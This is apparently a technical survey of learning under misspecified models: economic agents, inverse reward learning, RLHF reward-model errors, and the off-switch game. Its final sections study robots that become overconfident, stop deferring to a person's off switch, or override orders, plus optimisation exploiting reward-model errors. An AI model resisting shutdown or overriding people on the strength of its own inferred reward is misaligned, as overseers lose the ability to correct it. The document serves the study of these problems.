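The shares w are a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions:

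- It gives weight only to models that minimise K(θ, w).
- Every action with a positive share is a best action under that belief.

Here the belief only has to be the best available fit to the data that the agent's own behaviour produces, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium it has to be correct.

For the monopolist, neither price alone is an equilibrium. Let w be the share of periods at price 10. When w is small, the closest line has the highest allowed intercept, 40, and its slope is

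$$\beta=\frac{3+92w}{1+24w}$$

The two prices look equally good when the intercept is 12 times the slope, which means β = 10/3 and w = 1/36. If the firm has charged a price of 10 in more than 1/36 of past periods, the low price looks better, and if in fewer, the high price does. Apart from the noise in sales, the firm therefore charges 10 about once every 36 periods.

The firm's average revenue is then 66.7, only 2% below the 68 it would earn by always charging 2. Its fitted line predicts the same average, so total revenue gives the firm no reason to doubt the model. Checking sales at each price would reveal the problem, because the line predicts 6.7 sales at a price of 10 and the firm sells 2.

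An equilibrium exists under standard conditions, and if an agent's actions settle down, they settle on an equilibrium. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies the case where actions don't settle. It shows that the posterior eventually follows the frequencies of past actions, concentrating on whichever models are closest to the truth given those frequencies. The frequencies can settle even when the actions don't, as in some of Nyarko's examples, but in other cases they keep changing too.

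### Errors that feed themselves

The monopolist's mistakes partly correct themselves, because charging the wrong price produces evidence against that price. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies mistakes that grow instead. The agent in the paper is certain that its ability is higher than it really is, and uses Bayes' rule to learn about something else.

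Suppose a manager decides how much freedom to give a team. Average output is the manager's ability plus the team's ability, minus 0.8 times the gap between the freedom given and the team's ability. Both abilities are 0, but the manager is sure their own is 1.

The manager starts with the right belief about the team and gives it the right amount of freedom. Output should then be 1, but it averages 0. The manager concludes that the team's ability is −0.56, because 1 − 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.56 = 0, and gives it less freedom. This lowers output by more than the manager expected, which makes the team look even worse. If the manager keeps each policy long enough to learn its average output, and then relies on the newest data, the beliefs develop like this:

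| Revisions so far | Believed ability of the team | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 2 | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 |
| 3 | −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 |
| In the limit | −5 | −4 | −4 |

A manager who could not change the policy would have stopped at a belief of −0.56 and lost no output. The result is worse when mismatch reduces output more. If each unit of mismatch reduced output by 0.9 instead of 0.8, the belief would end at −10 and output at −9.

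An underconfident manager does much less damage. A manager who believes their own ability is −1 gives the team too much freedom, but the resulting loss makes the team look less impressive, and the manager's belief about the team stops at 0.56. With a fixed policy it would have reached 5, so in this case acting on new beliefs makes them more accurate.

Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs converge in this kind of problem under fairly mild conditions. They also show that the final belief passes a test comparing the errors in predicted output with the assumed noise, so more data from the final policy would not expose the mistake. Overconfidence is harmless in the long run if output depends only on the action and some combination of the two abilities, such as their sum. The manager then underrates the team by exactly enough to get the combination right.

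Some laboratory evidence supports this theory. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased participants experiment and gather new information did not help them and sometimes made things worse.

### Which choices can last

An agent may have several Berk–Nash equilibria, or one that it can't stay in. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) work out which single actions an agent can settle on. Their first theorem covers the case where several models tie for closest to the truth given an action but make different forecasts for it. The agent can then settle on that action only if it is a best choice under each of those models.

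In one of their examples, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but the seller believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy, while the lower range predicts 37.5% and the higher range 62.5%. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, so the log odds between them follow a random walk, as for the fair coin. Whenever the lower range becomes probable enough, the seller cuts the price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, as the higher range predicts, so the seller shifts belief back toward the higher range and returns to 5. A price of 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the seller never settles on it.

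The second theorem concerns stability. Call an action *uniformly strict* if it is the only best choice under every belief over its closest models. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that an action is uniformly strict if and only if we can make the probability that the agent converges to it as close to 1 as we like by starting the agent's beliefs near enough to the action's closest models.

A stable action need not be a good one. Suppose a seller and a rival each produce 1 or 2 units, and the seller earns its own output times (4.5 − their total output). The rival chooses after seeing the seller's output. It produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller produced 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller produced 2. The seller therefore earns 1.83 on average by producing 1 unit and 2.33 by producing 2.

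But the seller wrongly assumes the rival moves without seeing its choice. After a long run of low output, it expects the rival to keep producing 1.67 units on average, so it thinks high output would earn only 1.67. Both outputs are stable, and each has some chance of becoming permanent, whatever the seller believes at first.

### Whether exploration helps

Both theorems hold however much the agent cares about the future. A patient agent may try an action to gain information, but its choices can't settle until it no longer expects the information to justify the action. The theorems therefore describe agents that eventually stop exploring. If a rule forces the agent to try random actions in 5% of periods forever, its play never converges to a single action. The closest model then depends on the forced actions as well as the freely chosen ones, but only the freely chosen ones need to be optimal.

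Esponda and Pouzo emphasise that a misspecified agent's beliefs can remain wrong, and depend on its actions, even if it experiments forever.

Forced exploration works well when the agent has the right hypothesis about an untried action but gives it too little weight. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that could peg its currency to the dollar. The true chance of a speculative attack under a peg is 10%, but the bank considers both 10% and 90% possible. If it starts out nearly sure of 90%, it never pegs and so never learns the true chance. Every peg period without an attack would multiply the odds on 10% by nine, so a few trials would probably change its mind, even though its model of economic booms is wrong. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses a related idea to rule out equilibria that depend on never trying an action. It keeps only those that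 are limits of equilibria with ever smaller amounts of forced experimentation.

Forced exploration stops the monopolist's cycling but lowers its average revenue. Suppose the firm has to charge 10 in 5% of periods. The closest line is then about 40 − 3.45p, which makes the low price look better, so the firm chooses 2 whenever it is free to. Its average revenue is 65.6, less than the 66.7 it earned while cycling. If the exploration ends after 1,000 periods, the share of periods at price 10 falls back to 1/36 by period 1,800, and the cycle returns.

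Forcing the seller stuck at low output to produce high output in 10% of periods doesn't change which output it prefers. Its model uses a single average for the rival's output, whichever output the seller produces. The forced periods lower that average only from 1.67 to 1.63, and the seller prefers high output only when the average is below 1.5. To bring it that low, the seller would have to produce high output in more than half of all periods.

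Exploration can also spoil a decision that was right despite a wrong model. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker faces a tax rate that rises with income but believes it is constant. From small variations in income, the worker learns the correct rate for the next pound earned, and so chooses the right amount of work.

For example, suppose that the tax on an income of z is z²/4 and that earning it costs the worker z²/2 in effort. The best income is 2/3, and the worker finds it. Now suppose a rule makes the worker occasionally earn 1.5. If income otherwise hardly varies, the fitted line passes through the tax bills at the usual income and at 1.5, so it is steeper than the actual tax schedule at the usual income. The worker ends up choosing an income of 0.5, believing that the next pound is taxed at 50% when it is taxed at 25%.

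Whether exploration helps therefore depends on how the agent uses the results. The monopolist and the stuck seller would both find their best action by exploring a little and comparing the average payoff of each action, without a model that links the actions. That works with two actions but becomes impractical when there are too many to try each one repeatedly.

### Agents that doubt their own model

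None of these agents considers that its whole model might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo write in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) that research on agents that do consider this is just emerging. They cite Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) for decision rules that guard against the possibility.

The monopolist could apply such caution through the worst-case method of Watson and Holmes, judging each price by its lowest expected revenue under any distribution of sales within C nats of its forecast. Because sales have a standard deviation of 1, the worst case would lower expected sales by √(2C) units at either price, and so lower expected revenue five times as much at a price of 10 as at a price of 2.

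With C = 2, the firm charges 10 only once in 96 periods. With C above 8, it always charges 2, the right choice. An allowance of 8 nats is large, but the line 40 − 3p is 32 nats from the truth at a price of 10, so the caution is justified.

The firm can't see this while it charges 2, because the line fits those sales perfectly. If it adjusted C based on how well its model fit recent sales, a long run at the low price would make it less cautious, and it would try 10 again.

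### Tempering in sequential choice

Tempering with a fixed η doesn't move the closest model, so the monopolist's equilibrium stays the same. But tempering can keep the agent uncertain for longer, which affects how much it explores early on.

That is sometimes a disadvantage. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the outcome of the one it chose. A common method is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true. If the central bank used this method with a 1% probability on the lower risk of attack, it would try the peg about once in 100 periods. Three quiet trials would raise that probability to 88%. With η = 1/4, the bank would need twelve quiet trials to reach the same probability.

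Tempering is more useful when the posterior narrows too fast around a mediocre option. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, study this problem in *Bayesian optimization*, which searches for the highest point of an unknown function using few measurements, because each takes a lot of time or money. Each measurement updates a statistical model of the function, which is then used to choose where to measure next. The measurements cluster around the best point found so far, where the model's uncertainty can become too small.

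Their method sets η from the program's record of forecasts:

$$\hat\eta=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{\text{average predicted variance}+\text{noise variance}}{\text{average predicted variance}+\text{average squared error}}}\right\}$$

The predicted variance is the model's uncertainty about the function itself, excluding noise. If the predicted variance and the noise variance are both 1 and the squared error averages 7, η is 0.5. Even a correct model has an η below 1 at first, because its squared errors include both the noise and its uncertainty about the function. With both variances at 1, its squared errors average 2, so η is 0.82. The method therefore adds some early exploration even when the model is correct.

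Li and Luo prove an upper bound on the total regret of the search for a fixed η. A smaller η reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise, but very small values aren't always better, because another part comes from smoothing the data too heavily. The proof assumes that the model's family of functions can represent the true one, and it doesn't cover an η that changes during the search.

They tested the adaptive method on 61 benchmark problems with three rules for choosing the next point. *Probability of improvement* picks the point most likely to beat the current best, *expected improvement* also accounts for the size of the gain, and a third rule uses the squared gain. With expected improvement and normal noise, tempering did better on 39 problems and worse on 17. It did better on 36 and worse on 18 when the noise varied from place to place, but better on only 28 and worse on 31 when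 the noise was heavy-tailed.

Across all twelve combinations of noise and rule, tempering won nine, tied one and lost two. The lowest p-value Li and Luo give, 0.005 for the 39–17 result, would just miss the usual 5% threshold after a strict correction for twelve comparisons. The evidence suggests that tempering helps modestly on average.

They also searched for the iron–gallium–palladium alloy with the strongest magnetic response, using a smooth function fitted to 278 real measurements as the truth. These are the best voltages found after 30 steps, averaged over ten runs:

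| Rule for choosing the next alloy | Ordinary posterior | Tempered posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 5.39 | 6.26 |
| Expected improvement | 6.21 | 7.26 |
| Expected squared improvement | 7.44 | 6.77 |
| Max-value entropy search | 6.54 | 6.11 |

Tempering helped the first two rules, which explore less, and hurt the other two. The highest average came from an ordinary posterior with a rule that explores more. Someone whose search keeps returning to the same region could therefore try changing the rule before changing the posterior.

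## Inferring rewards when the true reward is not among the hypotheses

The monopolist with the wrong demand curve could see its own revenue, but an agent that acts on a person's behalf usually sees only what that person does and has to infer how good each outcome is for them. Researchers call this *reward learning*, or *inverse reinforcement learning* when the evidence is the person's actions over time.

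### The standard set-up

The agent starts with a prior π(θ) over reward functions r_θ. It also needs a choice model, which describes how a person with reward function r_θ picks an option c from a set C. The most common one treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*:

$$P(c\mid\theta,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}},\qquad \pi(\theta\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid\theta,C_i)$$

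A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the best option. With two options and β = 1, the log odds of picking an option equal its reward minus the other's, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is 1. When choices have later consequences, the reward in the formula includes expected future rewards.

The posterior normally settles on the reward function whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. This reward can be wrong because the true reward is not among the hypotheses, or because the choice model is wrong.

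Suppose a person compares pairs of paths for a robot arm and always picks the path that keeps the arm farther from her. The robot considers only rewards that depend on the arm's height above the table. If the farther path is also the lower one in 80% of the pairs, the closest of these rewards values the lower path ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, more than the higher path. The robot then carries things low even when that brings the arm closer to her.

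*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates a wrong choice model with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices. Suppose her reward for the cheap pack is 2 higher, but she notices it on only 20% of her trips. When she notices it, she buys it 88% of the time, so she buys it on 17.6% of all trips. A robot that assumes she always compares both packs settles on a reward that is 1.54 higher for the expensive one, even though the true reward is among its hypotheses.

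In both examples the closest reward predicts the overall choice frequencies perfectly, so a check on those frequencies would find nothing wrong.

### Which errors in the choice model are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors leave the conclusions intact when data are unlimited. The weaker of their two standards requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The stronger standard also requires it to rank all other policies in the same order.

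| Assumed choice model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that leave the best actions the most likely ones in every situation | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (people trade reward against keeping their actions random) | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Always optimal | None | None |

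The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates a fair amount of error in people's choices. If a person takes the best of three actions only 40% of the time, and each of the others 30% of the time, the inferred best policy is still correct. It is wrong for the shopper and for a procrastinator, because the choice they make most often is not their best one.

Other errors concern the *discount rate*, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They had presumed otherwise in the 2022 paper.

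For example, a person can make a sacrifice now for a reward of 1,000 next year. Her discount rate is 0.95, so the reward is worth 950 to her today. She loses 949 by making the sacrifice, and with a net gain of 1 she accepts 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.96 values the reward at 960, and infers from the same 73% acceptance rate that she loses 959. If someone then offers her 955 immediately for the same sacrifice, an agent using the learned reward refuses, although she would gain 6. Her choices depend on a difference of only 1 between two large amounts, and the small error in the discount rate changes one of those amounts by 10.

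If the hypotheses include every reward function, the cancelling amounts can be as large as we like. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). For any two different discount rates, however close, they find rewards for which the error reaches about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised reward functions. The same happens if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

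They also show that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who picks A over B 51% of the time and someone who does so 49% of the time have opposite preferences. This reversal often does little harm, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little reward. But a learner that doesn't know β can't tell near-indifference from strong preferences combined with very noisy choices.

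### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also start with a negative result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a possible person whose behaviour is extremely close to the choice model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, this person has to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

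Their main result is a bound on the average error. Write θ* for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the fitted ones, P* for the person's real choice probabilities, and P̃ for the choice model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[D\bigl(P^*(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde P(\cdot\mid\theta^*)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The constant c is the smallest curvature of the log loss as the reward parameters vary, and it must be positive for the bound to hold. For two options whose rewards differ by at most 3, c is about 0.045. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the error in the reward difference is then at most 0.67.

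This doesn't contradict the result on discount rates. In the sacrifice example, the choice model with the true reward gives accepting a lead of 11 and predicts that she will almost certainly accept, but she accepts only 73% of the time. The divergence is 2.4 nats, so an error of 0.01 in the discount rate causes a large error in predicted behaviour. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence in terms of the discount error, but for these payoffs the bound is 20,000 nats, which is too loose to rule out a large divergence.

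In their experiments, reward errors shrank steadily as the choice model improved. They simulated impatient and overconfident people in small grid worlds, and recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. This is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for large rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate also object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody knows how often the curvature condition holds. The bound seems a reasonable guide when the reward has a few well-understood parameters, but it is much less informative about a large, flexible set of rewards.

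### Options the person didn't have

Freedman and colleagues also simulated robots that were wrong about the available options. The simulated people demonstrated paths across grids containing lava. The regret below is relative to a robot that knew the real options. "Best option" means the best in either the real or the assumed set.

| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
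|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.06 |

Swapping the real and assumed sets turns the first row's kind of error into the second's, and vice versa. If the person would choose the same path from either set, and each set is equally likely to be the real one, the average regret is zero.

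The worst failures are in the last row, where regret reaches 24.7. Suppose a person can cross either nine or ten squares of lava, and takes the path with nine. If the robot thinks her options were zero, three or nine squares, it will conclude that she prefers more lava, when in fact she chose the path with less.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this reversal less likely. This seems a sensible default, but it wouldn't have helped with the shopper, whose robot already assumed too many options. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the robot's wider set led to a regret of 0.67.

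### People who are trying to teach

A person who knows that a robot is watching may choose actions to inform it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of someone showing a robot whether it may walk on grass. A *literal* person who doesn't mind the grass takes any short path, on grass or pavement, whereas a *pedagogic* one deliberately walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden, and it will be wrong if the person was simply walking.

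Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, so it is safer for a robot to mistake a pedagogic person for a literal one than the reverse. The proof follows from the definitions: a pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would, and the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

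They tested this on demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom earned a bonus if a learner did well. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason may be that people vary, since the pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did.

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan show why it might not, using a small example with two possible rewards and nine observations. One choice model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but the second gives the nine correct rewards a higher joint probability (14.8% against 12.5%). A choice model that predicts actions better, and so has lower log loss on behaviour, can therefore be worse at recovering the reward.

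### Noticing that an objective is missing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats apparent irrationality as a sign that the person's true reward may be missing from the robot's hypotheses. When a person pushes a robot arm, the robot computes how the push changes the features in its model, such as height above the table. It then finds the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on those features. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably trying to change something the model leaves out.

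The robot expresses this as an estimate of β for each correction:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 7 and a push of squared size 10, the estimate is 3.5 if the gentlest equivalent has squared size 9, and 0.44 if it has squared size 2. From labelled examples, the robot learns how likely each value of β̂ is when the correction concerns a known feature. It then makes a smaller update when that seems unlikely, much as tempering gives data less weight.

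In the user study, 12 participants pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. In half of the tasks, the robot's hypotheses lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the robot using the method had significantly lower regret than one that learned equally from every push (p = 0.001). In the other tasks, there was no detectable difference. Participants also reported having to undo fewer unwanted changes. The study was small and used a few hand-picked features, but it did test the case this section is about, where none of the robot's hypotheses can explain the corrections.

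The robot can still fail to notice that an objective is missing. If the person pushes the arm straight down to avoid a shelf the robot doesn't know about, the push is an efficient way to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she likes it low. It can also mistake a clumsy push for a sign of a missing objective. When the robot does detect a missing objective, it learns less from the correction but still doesn't know what she wanted.

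In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to full demonstrations by keeping a joint posterior over θ and β. They warn that misspecification gets harder to detect as the set of rewards becomes richer, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input as slightly noisy behaviour. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect the mismatch.

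### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function by hand and leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\ \propto\ \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\bigr)$$

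Here w* contains the true weights on the features φ, and w̃ contains the written ones. The expectation is over the paths ξ that a robot following w̃ would take in the training environment.

If that environment contains no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there, so the written reward provides no evidence about it. The posterior keeps the prior's full range of lava weights. The robot plans for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior, so it goes around the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

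According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the robot knows the training environment, the rewards the designer could have written, and how a robot would act on each of them. It also assumes that rewards are linear in features chosen beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that the prior must give weight to something close to the true reward.

Their own example of a bad feature set is colour. Suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red, and the features are the amounts of red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward that gives the target +1 and grass −0.2 must give lava +1.2. Every hypothesis that fits the training environment gives lava a higher reward than the target, so planning for the worst of them doesn't help.

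The prior's range also matters. If a shortcut across lava saves 0.5, the robot goes around when the prior allows lava weights down to −10, but crosses when the prior stops at −0.2, however bad lava really is.

### Reward models for language models

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual choice model is *Bradley–Terry*, which is the Boltzmann model with two options:

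$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood and don't compute a posterior. Pukdee and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood also targets the closest reward, so replacing the single fitted network with a full posterior normally wouldn't change what the scores converge to.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10, and each rater always picks the response they prefer. The fitted score of A is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Mean utility favours B by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces the 60–40 split exactly, so no check on new comparisons of A and B would reveal a problem. If the minority preferred B by only 0.1, the data would look the same, but mean utility would favour A by 0.56. (If each rater chose noisily according to the Boltzmann model, the score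 would favour B, but only by 0.25.)

Mean utility isn't obviously the right standard, since it requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. But fitting one score for everyone also combines their preferences, in a way nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry learning as a possible "hidden social welfare function". It says direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify how preferences vary between raters, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

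Preferences can also form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses, in which c beats b 64% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and b beats d 98% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If we weight each pair by how often the language model would produce it, {a, b} beats {c, d} in direct comparisons by 0.32 in average log odds. But the closest Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.07 lower on average for {a, b} than for {c, d}.

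### Low test error, high regret

A reward model can be accurate on test data and still lead to bad behaviour. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an *error-regret mismatch* and attribute it mainly to optimisation changing the distribution of responses. They prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow high regret.

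Suppose one harmful response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test data, and the reward model overrates it by 10 but scores every other response correctly. The average error is only 0.001. If all other responses are equally good, a language model that maximises the score always gives the harmful one. To keep regret below 0.1 however the errors are distributed, the average error on these data would have to be below 0.00001.

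Mild optimisation is safer. A developer who generates N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick the harmful response 1% of the time with N = 100 and 63% of the time with N = 10,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows with the reward model's largest error, and finds that a softer selection rule can help when the reward model is weak.

RLHF usually penalizes the model for moving away from the original language model. This makes the final probability of a response proportional to its original probability times e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The harmful response appears 1.5% of the time with λ = 2 and 69% of the time with λ = 1. Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist under such a penalty. The right value of λ depends on the size of the worst error, which the developer doesn't know.

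*Fidelity Regret* (2026) reports a related experiment that used an easily computed score in place of a learned reward. Fixed language models proposed designs and revised them, and regret rose from 0.60 with one round to 0.74 with five. The confidence intervals overlap, but regret rose only when the models could see the score, which suggests that optimisation caused the increase.

Some errors in a reward model are helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a common training method can stall for a very long time at a mediocre response that the language model already gives often. If the reward model wrongly scores this response as bad, training moves past it and true reward rises faster. Average error is therefore unreliable, because it can understate or overstate the harm a reward model does.

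### Whether flexible networks solve the problem

Modern reward models are large neural networks that can represent almost any scoring of responses, which makes the true reward less likely to be missing from the hypotheses. A flexible network that received the arm's distance from the person as an input could learn that she cares about it, and missing features are a common source of error. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the regret of such networks by separating situations where the best action is only slightly better than the others, so that mistakes lose little reward, from those where it is much better. But this regret is averaged over a fixed distribution of situations, so the bound doesn't cover responses that become common only after optimisation.

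Making the reward model more flexible also doesn't correct the choice model. The shopper's robot went wrong even though its set included the true reward. Skalse and Abate's results on discount rates hold when every reward function is allowed, and they depend on this because a restricted set might exclude the rewards that cancel. The disagreeing raters are a problem for any network that gives each response a single score.

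One could also make the choice model flexible and learn it together with the reward. But Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single dataset and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to determine both, so extra assumptions or other kinds of evidence are needed. For the shopper, a record of which packs she looked at would correct the error, but more purchases would not.

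## Deferring to people under a reward posterior that excludes the truth

A robot that has learned a wrong reward can still be fairly safe if people can stop it. Some researchers hope a robot will allow this without special programming, as long as it is unsure what people want. A person reaching for the off switch then gives the robot evidence about the reward, so a robot that aims to serve her has a reason to let her press it.

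### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

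A rational person allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ \ge\ 0$$

The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. For a normal belief with mean μ above 0 and standard deviation σ,

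$$\Delta=\sigma\,\phi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)). For a belief with mean 1, letting her decide is worth

| Standard deviation of the belief | Rational person | Boltzmann-rational person |
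|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | −0.26 |

At a standard deviation of 2, the robot assigns a 31% chance to the action being harmful, so her judgement is valuable. At 0.2, that chance is about 3 in 10 million, so the robot expects almost no benefit from asking a rational person and only mistakes from asking a fallible one. When the standard deviation is below about 1.4, it prefers not to ask the fallible person at all. That is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

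The calculation uses the robot's belief, right or wrong. Suppose that belief starts with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot learns from signals that it takes to be U plus normal noise, also with standard deviation 2. After 99 signals the belief's standard deviation is 0.2, even if the signals reflect something other than the person's values. If the action is really worth −1 to her, letting her decide would avoid a loss of 1. The robot estimates that benefit at 10⁻⁸, so a one-second delay could outweigh it and lead the robot not to ask.

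The loss of the incentive is a mathematical fact for this normal model. Saying that a large trained system would lose its incentive in the same way is an extrapolation, since such a system may not compute a posterior or choose actions by expected value.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot can always wait without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait if it knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, even a perfectly rational person and a correctly informed robot may do best if the robot sometimes acts without asking her. In their example, she knows which of two operating systems her computer runs, and the robot knows which one a piece of code suits. Always waiting earns 1 on average, while running the older, less dangerous code without asking and waiting only with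 the newer code earns 1.75. A robot with a concentrated but wrong posterior behaves as though it already knew everything the person could tell it.

Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

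### Learning from orders with missing features

The off-switch game takes the robot's belief as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its belief from a person's orders. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. She knows the weights, and the robot infers them by assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational.

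Milli and colleagues measure *obedience*, the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage*, the average extra reward it gets compared with a robot that always obeys. If the robot's model is right and it acts on the posterior mean of the reward weights, its advantage is never negative. The advantage is positive unless the human is perfectly rational, in which case the best robot always obeys. As the robot learns, it eventually follows only the human's optimal orders.

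They then simulated robots with the wrong features, using ten actions per round. Robots that lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the true model, but still eventually reached the highest possible advantage.

The robot arm from the previous section shows how missing features can do this. It considers only height and has learned to prefer low paths, so it obeys the person when the path farther from her is also the lower one, which happens four times out of five. In the remaining cases it overrides her, and it is wrong every time.

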